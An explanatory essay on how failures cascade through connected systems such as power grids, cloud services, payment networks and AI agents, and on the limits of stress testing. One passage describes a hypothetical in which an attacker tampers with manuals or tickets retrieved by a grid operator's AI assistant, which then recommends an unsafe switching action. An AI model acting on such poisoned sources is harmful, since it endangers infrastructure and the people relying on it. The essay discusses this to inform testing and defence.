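# Stress testing and real-time monitoring of interconnected automated systems

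## What stress testing and monitoring of connected automated systems involve

Stress testing means subjecting a system to conditions harsher than normal, in simulation or for real, and observing how it behaves. Real-time monitoring means measuring a running system continuously so that operators notice trouble in time to act. Engineers have long done both with single machines, and regulators have done both with single firms. The work is much harder when automated systems depend on one another, and a local fault can then become a general failure within minutes or seconds. This is already true of power grids, cloud services, payment networks and financial markets, and is becoming true of groups of AI agents.

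An ordinary bank payment depends on more of these systems than most customers would guess. On the morning of 20 October 2025, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland lost online banking and payments, according to IBTimes UK's *AWS Outage Affects Major UK Banks*. The cause was a failure involving a database and DNS (the internet's address book) at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. The faults arose in US-EAST-1, a cluster of data centres in Northern Virginia (Robinson, 2025, *Major AWS outage across US-East region breaks half the internet*).

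Data centres in Northern Virginia draw power from a grid run by the utility Dominion and the regional operator PJM. The grid also depends on the data centres' demand, because it must match supply to demand from second to second. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took out a 230-kilovolt line in the area. PJM reports that protective equipment removed the line correctly, but data centres unexpectedly disconnected and switched to their own back-up power, initially taking 2,970 megawatts of demand off the grid. Voltage on the grid rose as a result, and the American Public Power Association describes a second response to the high voltage. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. Two earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1,500 and 1,800 megawatts, which Energy Connects'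 *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* compares to a large nuclear plant.

The bank outage, which began in software, was separate from the grid event, which began on a power line. But the bank and the grid are part of the same chain of dependencies, and someone testing a British bank's payments would have to decide how much of that chain to include.

### How failure spreads

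Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. A house with a water tank in the attic is only loosely coupled to the water main, because the tank keeps the taps running for a while after the main fails. Margin is how far a system's current state is from the point where it starts to fail.

Suppose three parallel power lines share a load evenly, and each can carry 100 units. If each carries 60 and one fails, the other two carry 90 each and keep working. If each carries 70 and one fails, the other two must carry 105 each, so their protection disconnects them and the power goes out. This is a short cascade, a sequence in which each failure makes further failures more likely. The N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component, would limit each line to two-thirds of its capacity. An inspector who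 checked the lines one at a time would find nothing wrong at 70 units, because each line is well within its own rating.

In this example, the failure spreads because load passes to neighbours. The same thing happens when a main road closes and its traffic moves to the side streets and jams them.

Several parts can also fail together because they share a supplier, a component, a model or a flaw, which engineers call a common-mode failure. An office that runs its telephones, door locks and card reader over one broadband line loses all of them when a digger cuts the cable. The AWS outage was a common-mode failure that also hit customers of ANZ in Australia on the same day, as Retail Banker International's *AWS outage industry reaction* notes. The trouble did not have to spread from one bank to another. After newer outages at Microsoft and Google, the Bank of England similarly concluded in November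 2026 that financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

The remaining route is similar behaviour. Drivers who use the same navigation app get the same advice and fill the same lane without seeing one another. This is herding, in which many participants act alike at once, either by copying one another or by reacting the same way to a shared signal.

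Common-mode failure and herding are easy to confuse when firms share an AI model. If twenty firms rent the same model and the supplier's servers go down, all twenty lose the service, which is a common-mode failure. If the servers stay up and the model's output leads all twenty to sell, the firms are herding, even though nothing has broken. A standby supplier protects against the outage but may not reduce the herding.

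Real events combine these routes. Wharton thinks the likely cause of the 2026 event in Virginia was the way the data centres' equipment rides through short voltage disturbances. If so, many sites reacted alike to one signal, and their disconnection then changed the voltage for everyone still connected. Some routes are also hard to see on a map of cables and pipes. In *SoK*, a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a "cross-system cascade risk", in which shared software, common models and synchronised automation can connect organisations that have no physical link.

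### Testing, monitoring and containment

A stress test applies a chosen shock to a system and records how the system responds. Financial supervisors ask for a severe but plausible scenario, meaning one that is worse than normal experience but still credible. Software engineers often prefer fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a failure and see how the rest of the system responds. On live software, this is often called chaos engineering. In both cases, the result holds only for the system as it was on the day of the test and for the shock the testers thought to apply.

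Monitoring tracks what a system is doing now. Operators hope it will give them an early-warning signal, a statistic that changes before a large failure. They can easily miss silent degradation, where a service keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. For example, a fraud filter that processes every payment at its usual speed will look healthy on a dashboard of response times, even if it misses half the fraud.

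Containment is any measure that stops a failure from spreading, such as a trading halt or an automatic disconnection. Monitoring does not do this, although people often credit it with doing so. The AWS outage illustrates the difference. Amazon posted its first notice of errors at 12:11 a.m. Pacific time. By 1:26, Robinson reports, it was describing significant errors in one database service that were affecting others. Its notice of a potential root cause, reproduced in Payment Expert's *Live AWS outage* (2025), is timed 2:01. For those 110 minutes, Amazon could measure the failure but not identify its source, and the failure spread. Finer measurement might have shortened the search, but only a barrier between the database and the services that depended on it could have stopped the failure from spreading to them.

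A safeguard that contains a problem for one party can also cause a shock for another. A data centre that switches to its own generators protects its servers, as its owner intends. But when dozens switch at once, the grid instantly loses as much demand as a large power station can supply. Anyone judging whether a safeguard works therefore has to specify for whom it works.

### Why testing each part does not test the whole

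The Virginia event of July 2024 is an especially clear example. Power Magazine describes six successive electrical faults, all of which grid equipment detected and cleared properly, the slowest in 66 milliseconds. Voltage in the area dipped each time to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1.5 gigawatts of demand then dropped off the grid, from some 60 sites by the count in Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. The customers' equipment, following the customers' settings, had disconnected all of that demand without any action by the grid's own equipment.

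Most of the lasting loss, roughly 1.26 gigawatts, came on the third dip. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls the design practice behind this "3 strikes you're out".

Each part could have passed its own test, because the grid's protection cleared its faults and the data centres' equipment did what its owners had set it to do. Yet NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, records in its *Incident Review* that grid operators had not anticipated the loss. To find the problem beforehand, a tester would have had to try several voltage dips in a row at many sites at once, using the customers' real settings, which belonged to companies that the grid operators do not run. A good explanation was not enough to prevent the similar event two years later, which was about two and a half times as large.

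Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, make the corresponding argument for AI systems. They describe a stack of eleven layers, from hardware and power at the bottom to the agent at the top, and argue that nobody can secure reliability one layer at a time because errors move up and down between layers. A biased dataset may look acceptable to the team that maintains the data and still distort a decision several layers above. They therefore want monitoring across layers that can detect anomalies that are small in each layer and significant only in combination. They add that a group of agents can produce a harmful outcome even when each agent behaves as intended, and that some of these outcomes appear only at scale. Their argument is conceptual, and experiments are needed to determine how often such failures occur.

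Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant that searches manuals and incident tickets. An attacker tampers with one of those sources. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and an engineer short of time accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. Other tools reuse the same wrong information. Testing the assistant on clean documents, or the engineer with a reliable assistant, would have missed this failure.

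Testing individual parts is still useful, even though passing these tests isn't evidence about the connections between them. The tests are cheap and can be repeated often, and a grid full of faulty relays would be much worse than the one in Virginia.

### Where the methods came from

Grid engineers adopted these practices first. On 9 November 1965 a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and in 1968 the utilities founded the council that later became NERC to coordinate how they planned and ran their networks. The N-1 rule belongs to that tradition. Large-scale bank stress tests followed the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the Federal Reserve and other US supervisors tested the nineteen largest bank holding companies against a common adverse scenario and published the results for each bank. Internet companies changed their approach around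 2010, when Netflix was moving its service to Amazon's cloud and wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off the company's servers at random so that its engineers had to build software that could survive the loss. Practitioners in these fields still differ in the risks they will take. Bank supervisors mostly rely on models because they won't close a working bank to see how others respond, as Netflix could do with a live server.

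### What AI changes

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out sequences of actions by itself. In her June speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's Breeden (2026) expects finance to run more autonomously, and at greater speed and scale, as such agents spread. She worries about herding in markets, where agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. In her view, it is no longer enough to ask whether each firm uses its models well without also asking whether the system as a whole can "observe and contain" what the models do together.

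The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, have surveyed firms about their use of AI since 2019, and published their fourth survey on 26 October 2026. Of 196 respondents, 86% reported using AI, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Among the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. These figures describe only the firms that took part.

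So autonomy is mostly still to come, at least in large institutions. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body, says that no AI in wholesale trading operates with full autonomy and that human traders keep the power to intervene. It adds that fixed limits on price, order size and position sit outside the AI and apply before any order reaches the market. The review draws on discussions with FMSB's members, who have an interest in that conclusion, though the survey also suggests that autonomy is limited. Retail trading looks different, as Chmiel's *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (2026) counts at least ten brokers and platform vendors that connected agents to live client accounts between January and June 2026.

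FMSB's fixed limits provide some protection because they restrict what any one firm's model can do. They provide less protection when a hundred firms sell in the same minute, each within its own limits. The same problem arose with the three power lines, each of which was within its own rating.

Speed alone is not new, since trading programs and grid relays acted within fractions of a second long before language models were involved. But a tester can go through the short list of things a relay can do, which isn't possible for an agent that plans its own steps. Breeden also doubts that a person can realistically check every action an agent takes, and FMSB relies on that check as a safeguard. Breeden and FMSB are partly describing different years, and I expect their disagreement to narrow as more agents act without approval.

 

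Firms already rely heavily on a few suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that in the October survey the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of AI models for 54%. Firms described many of the cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan. Nine of Chmiel's ten retail products named the same model, Anthropic's Claude. These figures help identify where a common-mode failure could start and which firms might receive the same advice at the same time when markets are under stress. They don't measure how much of a market would move together, because they are counts of relationships and products rather than amounts of money or trades.

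### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how connected systems fail and on whether tests and monitoring help.

| Kind of evidence | Question it helps to answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | When does a small failure grow into a large one? | Real systems seldom fit the assumptions |
| Investigations of real failures | What happened, and in what order? | Few cases, each with its own circumstances |
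| Simulation | What might follow a shock that nobody would try for real? | The result depends on how the model's participants behave |
| Experiments with AI agents | Do agents herd or pass errors to one another? | Artificial tasks, often in small groups |
| Tests on live systems | Does this system survive this fault today? | Nobody can safely cause the worst faults |
| Observation in operation | Is the margin shrinking now? | Warnings can be false or come too late |

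## How failures spread: the mathematical models

Mathematical models can explain why a network that has survived many small failures may collapse after one that is only slightly larger. They leave out nearly everything about a real grid or bank to trace the consequences of a single mechanism. The simplest mechanism is the one that brought down the three parallel power lines, where the remaining lines had to take over the load of the line that failed.

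### Load redistribution

Suppose ten parallel lines share a total load of 80 equally, so each carries 8. Each line can carry up to 10 and disconnects if its load goes above that. If one line fails, the other nine carry 8.9 each. If two fail, the other eight carry exactly 10 each and stay connected. If three fail, the remaining seven would have to carry 11.4 each, so they all disconnect. If the total load is 92 instead, each line starts at 9.2, and losing any one puts 10.2 on each of the others, so they all disconnect.

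When demand rose by 15%, the number of lines the system could lose without failing fell from two to none. The N-1 rule requires the system to carry its full load after losing any one line. The remaining nine lines can carry 90 between them, so 90 is the maximum load under the rule. No line disconnects and no customer loses power when the load passes 90, so the change is not visible. The relevant margin is therefore the difference between the current load and 90.

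Yağan (2015), in *Robustness of power systems under a democratic fiber bundle-like model*, worked out the general case for a large number of lines. If every line carries the same load and has spare capacity equal to a fraction α of that load, losing a share of the lines up to α/(1+α) causes no further failures, but losing any more causes all the remaining lines to fail. In the example with a load of 80, α is 0.25 and the critical share is one-fifth, or two lines in ten. Yağan suggests that this could explain how a large system that has withstood similar disturbances collapses after a small one.

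Equal loads are the best case. Suppose instead that five lines carry 4 units each and can take 5, while the other five carry 12 and can take 15. The total load is still 80 and the total capacity still 100. If one of the large lines fails, its 12 units add 1.3 to each of the other nine lines. The small lines now carry 5.3 and disconnect. The four remaining large lines must then carry 20 units each, so they fail too. One failure is now enough to bring down the whole system, compared with three when the loads were equal, even though overall spare capacity is 20% in both cases.

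When a power line fails, the flow of electricity readjusts across the whole network, not just on neighbouring lines. Scala and De Sanctis Lucentini (2015), in *The equal load-sharing model of cascade failures in power grids*, use equal sharing as an average of this long-range effect. With line capacities based on standard test networks, they also find a sudden breakdown, often without warning, that is sharper in larger systems. They acknowledge that their model keeps the total load constant, whereas in a real blackout it falls as customers lose their supply, and that their network can't split into islands, which sometimes saves part of a real one. These simplifications exaggerate how far the collapse spreads, but they give little reason to doubt that it can start suddenly.

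Adding capacity is a less reliable remedy in real layouts than in the ten-line example, where it always works. *Limits of Predictability of Cascading Overload Failures in Spatially-Embedded Networks* (2017) cites an earlier study of the European grid in which more spare capacity did not steadily reduce the severity of cascades. One plausible reason is that delaying a line's failure changes where the load goes when it does fail.

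### Branching processes

The load model requires the capacity of every line, and it covers only overloads. Large blackouts also involve faulty relays, voltage problems and operator mistakes, and nobody can list every combination. A branching process instead counts failures regardless of cause. It treats a cascade as a family tree in which each "parent" failure has a random number of "children", with an average of λ.

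One failure leads on average to λ failures in the next generation, λ² in the one after, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1−λ).

The expected total is 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The increase from 0.9 to 0.99 would be hard to detect in any measurement of λ, yet it multiplies the expected damage by ten. When λ is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and a cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail.

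The average cascade size can also be a poor guide to the typical cascade. With λ at 0.9, and the usual assumption that the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, about 41% of failures cause no others, and nearly three-quarters of cascades end with five failures or fewer. The average is 10 only because a few cascades are very large. A system close to the critical point (λ = 1) can therefore still produce a run of small, harmless incidents.

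λ can be estimated from ordinary outage logs. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, took 8,864 automatic line outages that a North American utility had recorded over ten years and sorted them by time alone. A gap of more than an hour starts a new cascade, because operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new stage, because fast automatic equipment has finished acting by then. The result was 5,227 cascades, with 6,254 outages in their opening stages and the remaining 2,610 in later ones. Every outage is a potential parent and the later ones are the children, so λ is 2,610 divided by 8,864, or 0.29. On average, each initial outage brought the total to only 1.4.

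Outages spread more readily as a cascade progresses. The 6,254 initial outages led to 1,143 in the next stage, a ratio of 0.18. Those led to 434 more, a ratio of 0.38. The ratio kept rising, then levelled off at around 0.75, though the data were noisy. At that rate, each further outage eventually leads to three more on average, compared with 0.4 at the overall rate. Dobson and Carreras calculate that reducing λ in the early stages does more to prevent long cascades than reducing it later, which is an argument for containing failures quickly.

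One possible reason the ratio rises is that each outage weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. Another is that the cascades that last for many stages mostly happen on days that were bad from the start. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) provide some support for the second explanation in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*. They applied the same sorting to 14 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration, in the north-western United States, and found that λ was 0.28 overall, 0.55 in cascades where the dispatchers had recorded a weather-related cause, and 0.13 in the others.

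But the 0.55 partly reflects outages that share a cause. If a storm brings down one line and then another twenty minutes later, the method counts the second as a child of the first, even if the first had no effect on it. Dobson and colleagues point this out, and they estimate that the average line failed at a rate of 8.1 times a year during storms, against 1.1 otherwise. The difference may not matter to an operator who has to deal with every outage in the same hour, but it matters a lot to an engineer choosing between trimming trees and redesigning the protection equipment.

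The same records show that the likelihood of an event falls slowly as its size increases. In the 2010 data, the probability of a given number of outages fell roughly as that number raised to the power −2.8, so an event with twice as many outages was about seven times rarer. If the probability had fallen as it does for coin tosses, very large events would hardly ever happen. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) says it is well established that the amount of power lost in blackouts follows a similar pattern.

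A branching process can also cover more than one system. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) gives each type of failure its own rate of spread to every other type. Suppose each failure in a power grid causes an average of 0.5 further failures in the grid and 0.4 in a communications network, and each communications failure causes 0.5 in its own network and 0.4 in the grid. Engineers who test either system while the other stays healthy will measure 0.5 and expect a total of 2 failures. When the two are connected, each failure causes 0.9 others and the expected total is 10. If the cross-effect rises from 0.4 to 0.5, λ reaches 1 and the expected total is no longer finite.

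### Networks that depend on one another

A branching process doesn't record which nodes are connected, so it can't represent a node that fails because it has been cut off from the rest of the network. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) built a model around that kind of failure in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010. In their example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need the stations for power.

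The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes and random links inside each. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. The cascade begins when a random share of A's nodes fails, which causes their partners in B to fail. Some surviving nodes in A are now cut off from the main body, so they and their partners fail too. Those losses cut off more nodes in B, which fail along with their partners in A. This continues until no more nodes fail.

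If each node has four links on average, a single network keeps a main body until it has lost 75% of its nodes, and that body shrinks gradually towards nothing as the loss approaches this point. Two interdependent networks with the same average collapse after an initial loss of about 39%. The part that still works in both networks drops from about 31% of the nodes just before that point to practically none just after it. In general, with an average of k links per node, the share of nodes that must survive the initial failure is 1/k for one network and 2.4554/k for the pair. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, also contrasts continuous decline in isolated networks with abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

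Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, make interdependent networks more fragile than those without hubs but with the same average number of links. In a single network with a few hubs, most random failures miss the hubs. When two such networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail along with it.

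Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht took a more favourable view of interconnection in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011). They used a sandpile model, in which grains of load fall on nodes at random. A node that holds more grains than it has links topples and sends one grain to each neighbour, which may topple them too. They ran the model on simplified random networks and on two real grids in the south-eastern United States, which had 439 and 504 connection points and only eight links between them. In the random networks, raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a large cascade in either network by 70%, because each network could pass excess load to the other. With more links than that, the chance began to rise again.

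Even in the favourable range, small cascades become more frequent, and the largest cascades across the two networks combined become larger, because the extra links allow the system to hold more load. If the two networks differ, only one of them can have the number of links that suits it best. A grid owner who adds connections to protect their own grid may therefore increase the risk to everyone.

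The two models disagree mainly because a link means something different in each. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a link is a dependency, so a node fails when its partner does, while in Brummitt and colleagues' model it is an outlet for load. A control centre's only power supply is the first kind of link, and a cable between two grids that can take on each other's load is closer to the second. Batteries and generators weaken a dependency, but the 2009 model includes neither. A tester mapping connected systems should therefore record what each link does, because adding links may help or hurt.

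Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, doubt that a map of connections is enough to describe how a grid fails, an objection that applies to both models. When a node fails, many models based on such maps pass its load to the nearest neighbours, but current follows Kirchhoff's laws. In their small example, the power takes a different route and one of the neighbours ends up carrying none.

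They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. For each simulation, they compared the loss of paths to generators, a measure based only on connections, with the size of the blackout in a model that recalculates power flows after each failure. The correlation was 0.477 across all simulations and only 0.210 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut less than 10% of these paths still produced very large blackouts. Attacks on the nodes with the most links caused the greatest loss of paths, but attacks on the nodes carrying the most power caused the largest blackouts. Removing ten of these high-power nodes blacked out 72% of the load on average, compared with 20% for ten nodes chosen at random.

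Hines and colleagues compared one model with another, and their own simplifies the physics, so they have not shown how a real blackout would unfold. Their evidence is still enough to rule out using the 39% threshold, or the sandpile model's best number of links, as an engineering figure for an actual grid. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) also recalculates flows as lines fail, and finds that the risk depends on the cascade's path as well as on the first outage. The remaining lesson of the interdependence models is that a pair of networks can collapse abruptly where each alone would decline gradually.

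### Payment networks

In finance, a shortfall in payment passes from one party to the next. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) gives a rule for working out how much each firm can pay when that depends on what other firms pay it. A firm pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise, it pays out everything it has, including what it receives from others, and its creditors share the money in proportion to what it owes them. Its shareholders get nothing until the creditors are paid in full, but they don't have to put in more money.

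Suppose A owes B 10 but has only 6, and B owes C 10 but has only 3 before A pays. A pays B 6, which gives B 9. B pays all of it to C, so C loses 1. A's shortfall was 4, and B's own money absorbed 3 of it, in the same way that spare capacity on a power line absorbs extra load. If B had started with 4, it would have paid in full and C would have lost nothing.

A chain like this is easy to solve from one end, but real debts often form loops. If C also owes money to A, then A's payment depends on C's, which depends on B's, which depends on A's. Eisenberg and Noe proved that some set of payments always satisfies the rule, and that under mild conditions there is only one. They also gave an efficient way to calculate it.

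The conditions exclude cases where the payment rule has more than one solution. If A, B and C each owe the next 10 in a circle and none of them has any cash, the rule holds both when everyone pays 10 and when nobody pays anything. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022) removes the ambiguity by taking payments to be zero when there is no outside money to start them. If A has one unit of cash, the only solution is that everyone pays in full, since that unit can go round the circle ten times. Payments can therefore stop for lack of a small amount of cash, even when no firm owes more than it is owed. A test based only on each firm's total assets and debts would miss this.

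The rule also assumes that default costs nothing. In the chain, the losses of B and C add up to exactly A's shortfall of 4. If B's default used up 2 units in legal fees and hurried sales, C would receive 7 and lose 3. Calculations that use the plain rule are therefore likely to understate the losses from direct debts.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) argues that more lending links make a financial system safer when shocks are small but less safe when they are large. Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of 2, and a borrower defaults, costing its lenders 10. If all ten banks lent equally, each loses 1 and survives, but if one bank made the whole loan, it fails. If the loss is 30 instead, ten equal lenders lose 3 each and all fail, whereas a single lender would fail alone. Spreading the loss equally makes the outcome worse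 once the loss exceeds 20, the total the ten banks can absorb.

When links are weak, most of the rest of the single lender's loss falls on the failed bank's more senior creditors, which protects the other banks, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2013), a summary of the same research. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) credits Gai and Kapadia with the term "robust-yet-fragile" for densely linked networks that withstand moderate shocks but fail in severe ones. The ten power lines had the same property, since sharing the load let them survive two failures but made them all fail together after three. A stress test with only moderate shocks will therefore tend to favour the networks that do worst in a severe one.

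### Shared causes

In all these models, something passes from one part to another. In a common-mode failure, a shared cause makes several parts fail without any such transfer. Keeping a spare, the usual remedy, may not help, because the same cause can disable the spare too.

Suppose a company has two back-up systems, each of which fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. If the failures have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both fail is

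p² + ρp(1−p), where p is the chance that one fails.

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the risk, to about 2 in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, raises it to about 11 in 10,000.

Adding more spares doesn't help much when a single cause can disable every system at once. Suppose each system still fails 1% of the time, but one in ten of those failures comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty software update. The shared cause then disables all the systems once in 1,000 attempts, however many spares there are.

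| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The third and fourth systems each cost as much as the second but add almost no protection. Removing the shared cause of failure, for instance by updating the systems on different days, would help far more than buying a fifth. A firm that rents two AI models as back-ups for each other has a similar problem if both run in the same data centre.

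Dobson and colleagues examined grid records for the outages that opened each cascade, before failures had much time to spread. In 8.4% of cases, two lines went out together. If lines failed independently, this would happen in at most 0.2% of cases. In 55% of these double outages, the two lines shared a connection point, compared with 2% of pairs drawn at random. The researchers suggest that one likely cause is protection equipment in substations that disconnects two lines in response to a single fault. Pairs without a shared connection point were less common but more likely to lead to further outages (25% of the time, against 16% for the rest). A test list that includes only neighbouring lines would therefore miss the pairs whose outages are more likely to spread.

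### What a tester can take from the models

The first thing to measure is the margin left after a loss. In the ten-line example, this meant finding the load of 90 at which losing one line brings down the system, and checking how often demand comes near it. In a payment network, the equivalent is the largest default the lenders can absorb without any of them failing. Both figures should come from the busiest hour, since the margin may look large on an average day.

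Calculating λ requires a log with accurate times. Testers should calculate it separately for bad days, and should count the failures that cross from one organisation to another. Counting those requires logs from both organisations and clocks that agree, which may be hard to obtain. To find shared parts, testers need an inventory of suppliers, software versions, power feeds and settings, because two systems from different manufacturers can still share a certificate that expires for both on the same night.

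Testers must supply the inputs for all of these models. If a tester estimates λ at 0.9 and could be wrong by 0.05 either way, the expected total is between about 7 and 20 failures. An estimate from ten quiet years may also be a poor guide once the system has new equipment or new customers. A model of overloaded lines also doesn't include devices that disconnect on the third voltage dip, as data centre equipment did in Virginia. Someone has to discover that such a device exists before adding it to the model.

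People's responses are even harder to include. When three of the ten lines fail, an operator who cuts off 10 units of demand before the protection acts can keep the other seven running. The load model doesn't include how long the operator has to act, which could be minutes or a fraction of a second. In the payment example, people's responses could make the failures worse. If C hears that A is in trouble and refuses to lend to B that morning, B may fail for lack of money it could have borrowed the day before. Eisenberg and Noe's rule doesn't account for this effect of rumours on lending.

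## How much a test can prove

Testers who know how failures spread can decide what to look for, but they still have to run the tests. Most systems can fail in far more ways than anyone has time to test, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test of reasonable length.

### Too many combinations

Suppose a system has 1,000 components, and a simulation needs one second to work out what happens when a given set of them fails.

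| Components that fail together | Number of cases | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | 5.8 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 5.3 years |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | about 1,300 years |

A thousand computers working in parallel would finish the triples in two days. But these counts cover only components that fail at the same moment and at one level of demand. If the order of failure matters, each triple becomes six cases, and testing those for every hour of the day makes 144. The triples would then take the thousand computers nine months. The list would still omit shocks that aren't component failures, such as the repeated voltage dips in Virginia.

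Testers shorten the list by screening, as grid operators do when they choose which contingencies to study. A rough calculation that takes a thousandth of a second could rank all the triples in about two days. Running the full simulation on the worst 1% would take another 19 days. This works only if the rough calculation never ranks a dangerous triple among the harmless ones, and that error is most likely when components interact in a way the calculation leaves out.

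Another shortcut is to test only components that are directly connected. If each component has ten neighbours, that leaves at most 45,000 triples, or half a day's work. But this would miss cases like the double outages in the Bonneville records where the two lines shared no connection point.

Screening is harder still for software. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 90, so an engineer can test the heaviest load and skip the lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity and fails because of "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than excessive levels of an identifiable stress. A program that handles 10,000 messages a second may still crash at 200 if two of them arrive in an unusual order.

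### Rare failures

A tester can check the screening by sampling the triples it discarded. Suppose the tester runs the full simulation on 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds no failures. If a share p of the discarded triples were dangerous, the chance of finding none in n tries would be (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in about 3/p trials can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below p. The confidence level means that a system with a failure probability of p or more would produce such a clean run at most 5% of the time. The 3,000 clean runs therefore support the claim that fewer than one in 1,000 discarded triples is dangerous. But the screening discarded about 164.5 million triples, so up to 164,500 of them could still be dangerous.

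The rule also applies to real equipment. Showing that a back-up generator fails to start less than 1% of the time takes 300 starts without a failure, or 25 years of monthly tests. If one start fails, the number needed rises to about 474. The tests must also resemble real use, because 300 starts in mild weather are poor evidence that the generator will start in a winter storm.

For a system that runs continuously, each hour of operation counts as a trial. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months. For a claim of less than one in a billion hours, it takes three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

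That target comes from aviation. Littlewood and Strigini cite one catastrophic failure per billion hours as the usual limit for equipment in civil airliners, and they don't consider it too strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The limit excludes software faults. The certification guidance of the time set no numerical target for those, on the grounds that the available methods couldn't give enough confidence that software had met one.

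Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), found that running many copies of a system at once shortens testing, but not enough to make it practical. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see a single failure. Few projects can afford more than ten copies of such a system.

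Testers could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend, and those of five similar programs, to the point where each program would meet the target. The last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

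The waits become so long because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data on a command and control system, it took nearly 12 times as much total testing to make the average time between failures about 3.6 times as long. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

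Butler and Finelli's remaining option was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs and the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. But as with back-up systems that share a cause of failure, the calculation depends on independence, which testers can't confirm at such low rates. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

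The assumption that different versions of a program fail independently has also proved wrong where researchers could check it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. They failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately can still get the same ones wrong.

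These arguments are strongest for systems that process inputs all the time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. A trading halt or an emergency cut-off seldom has to act, so it is closer to this case than a flight computer is. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all.

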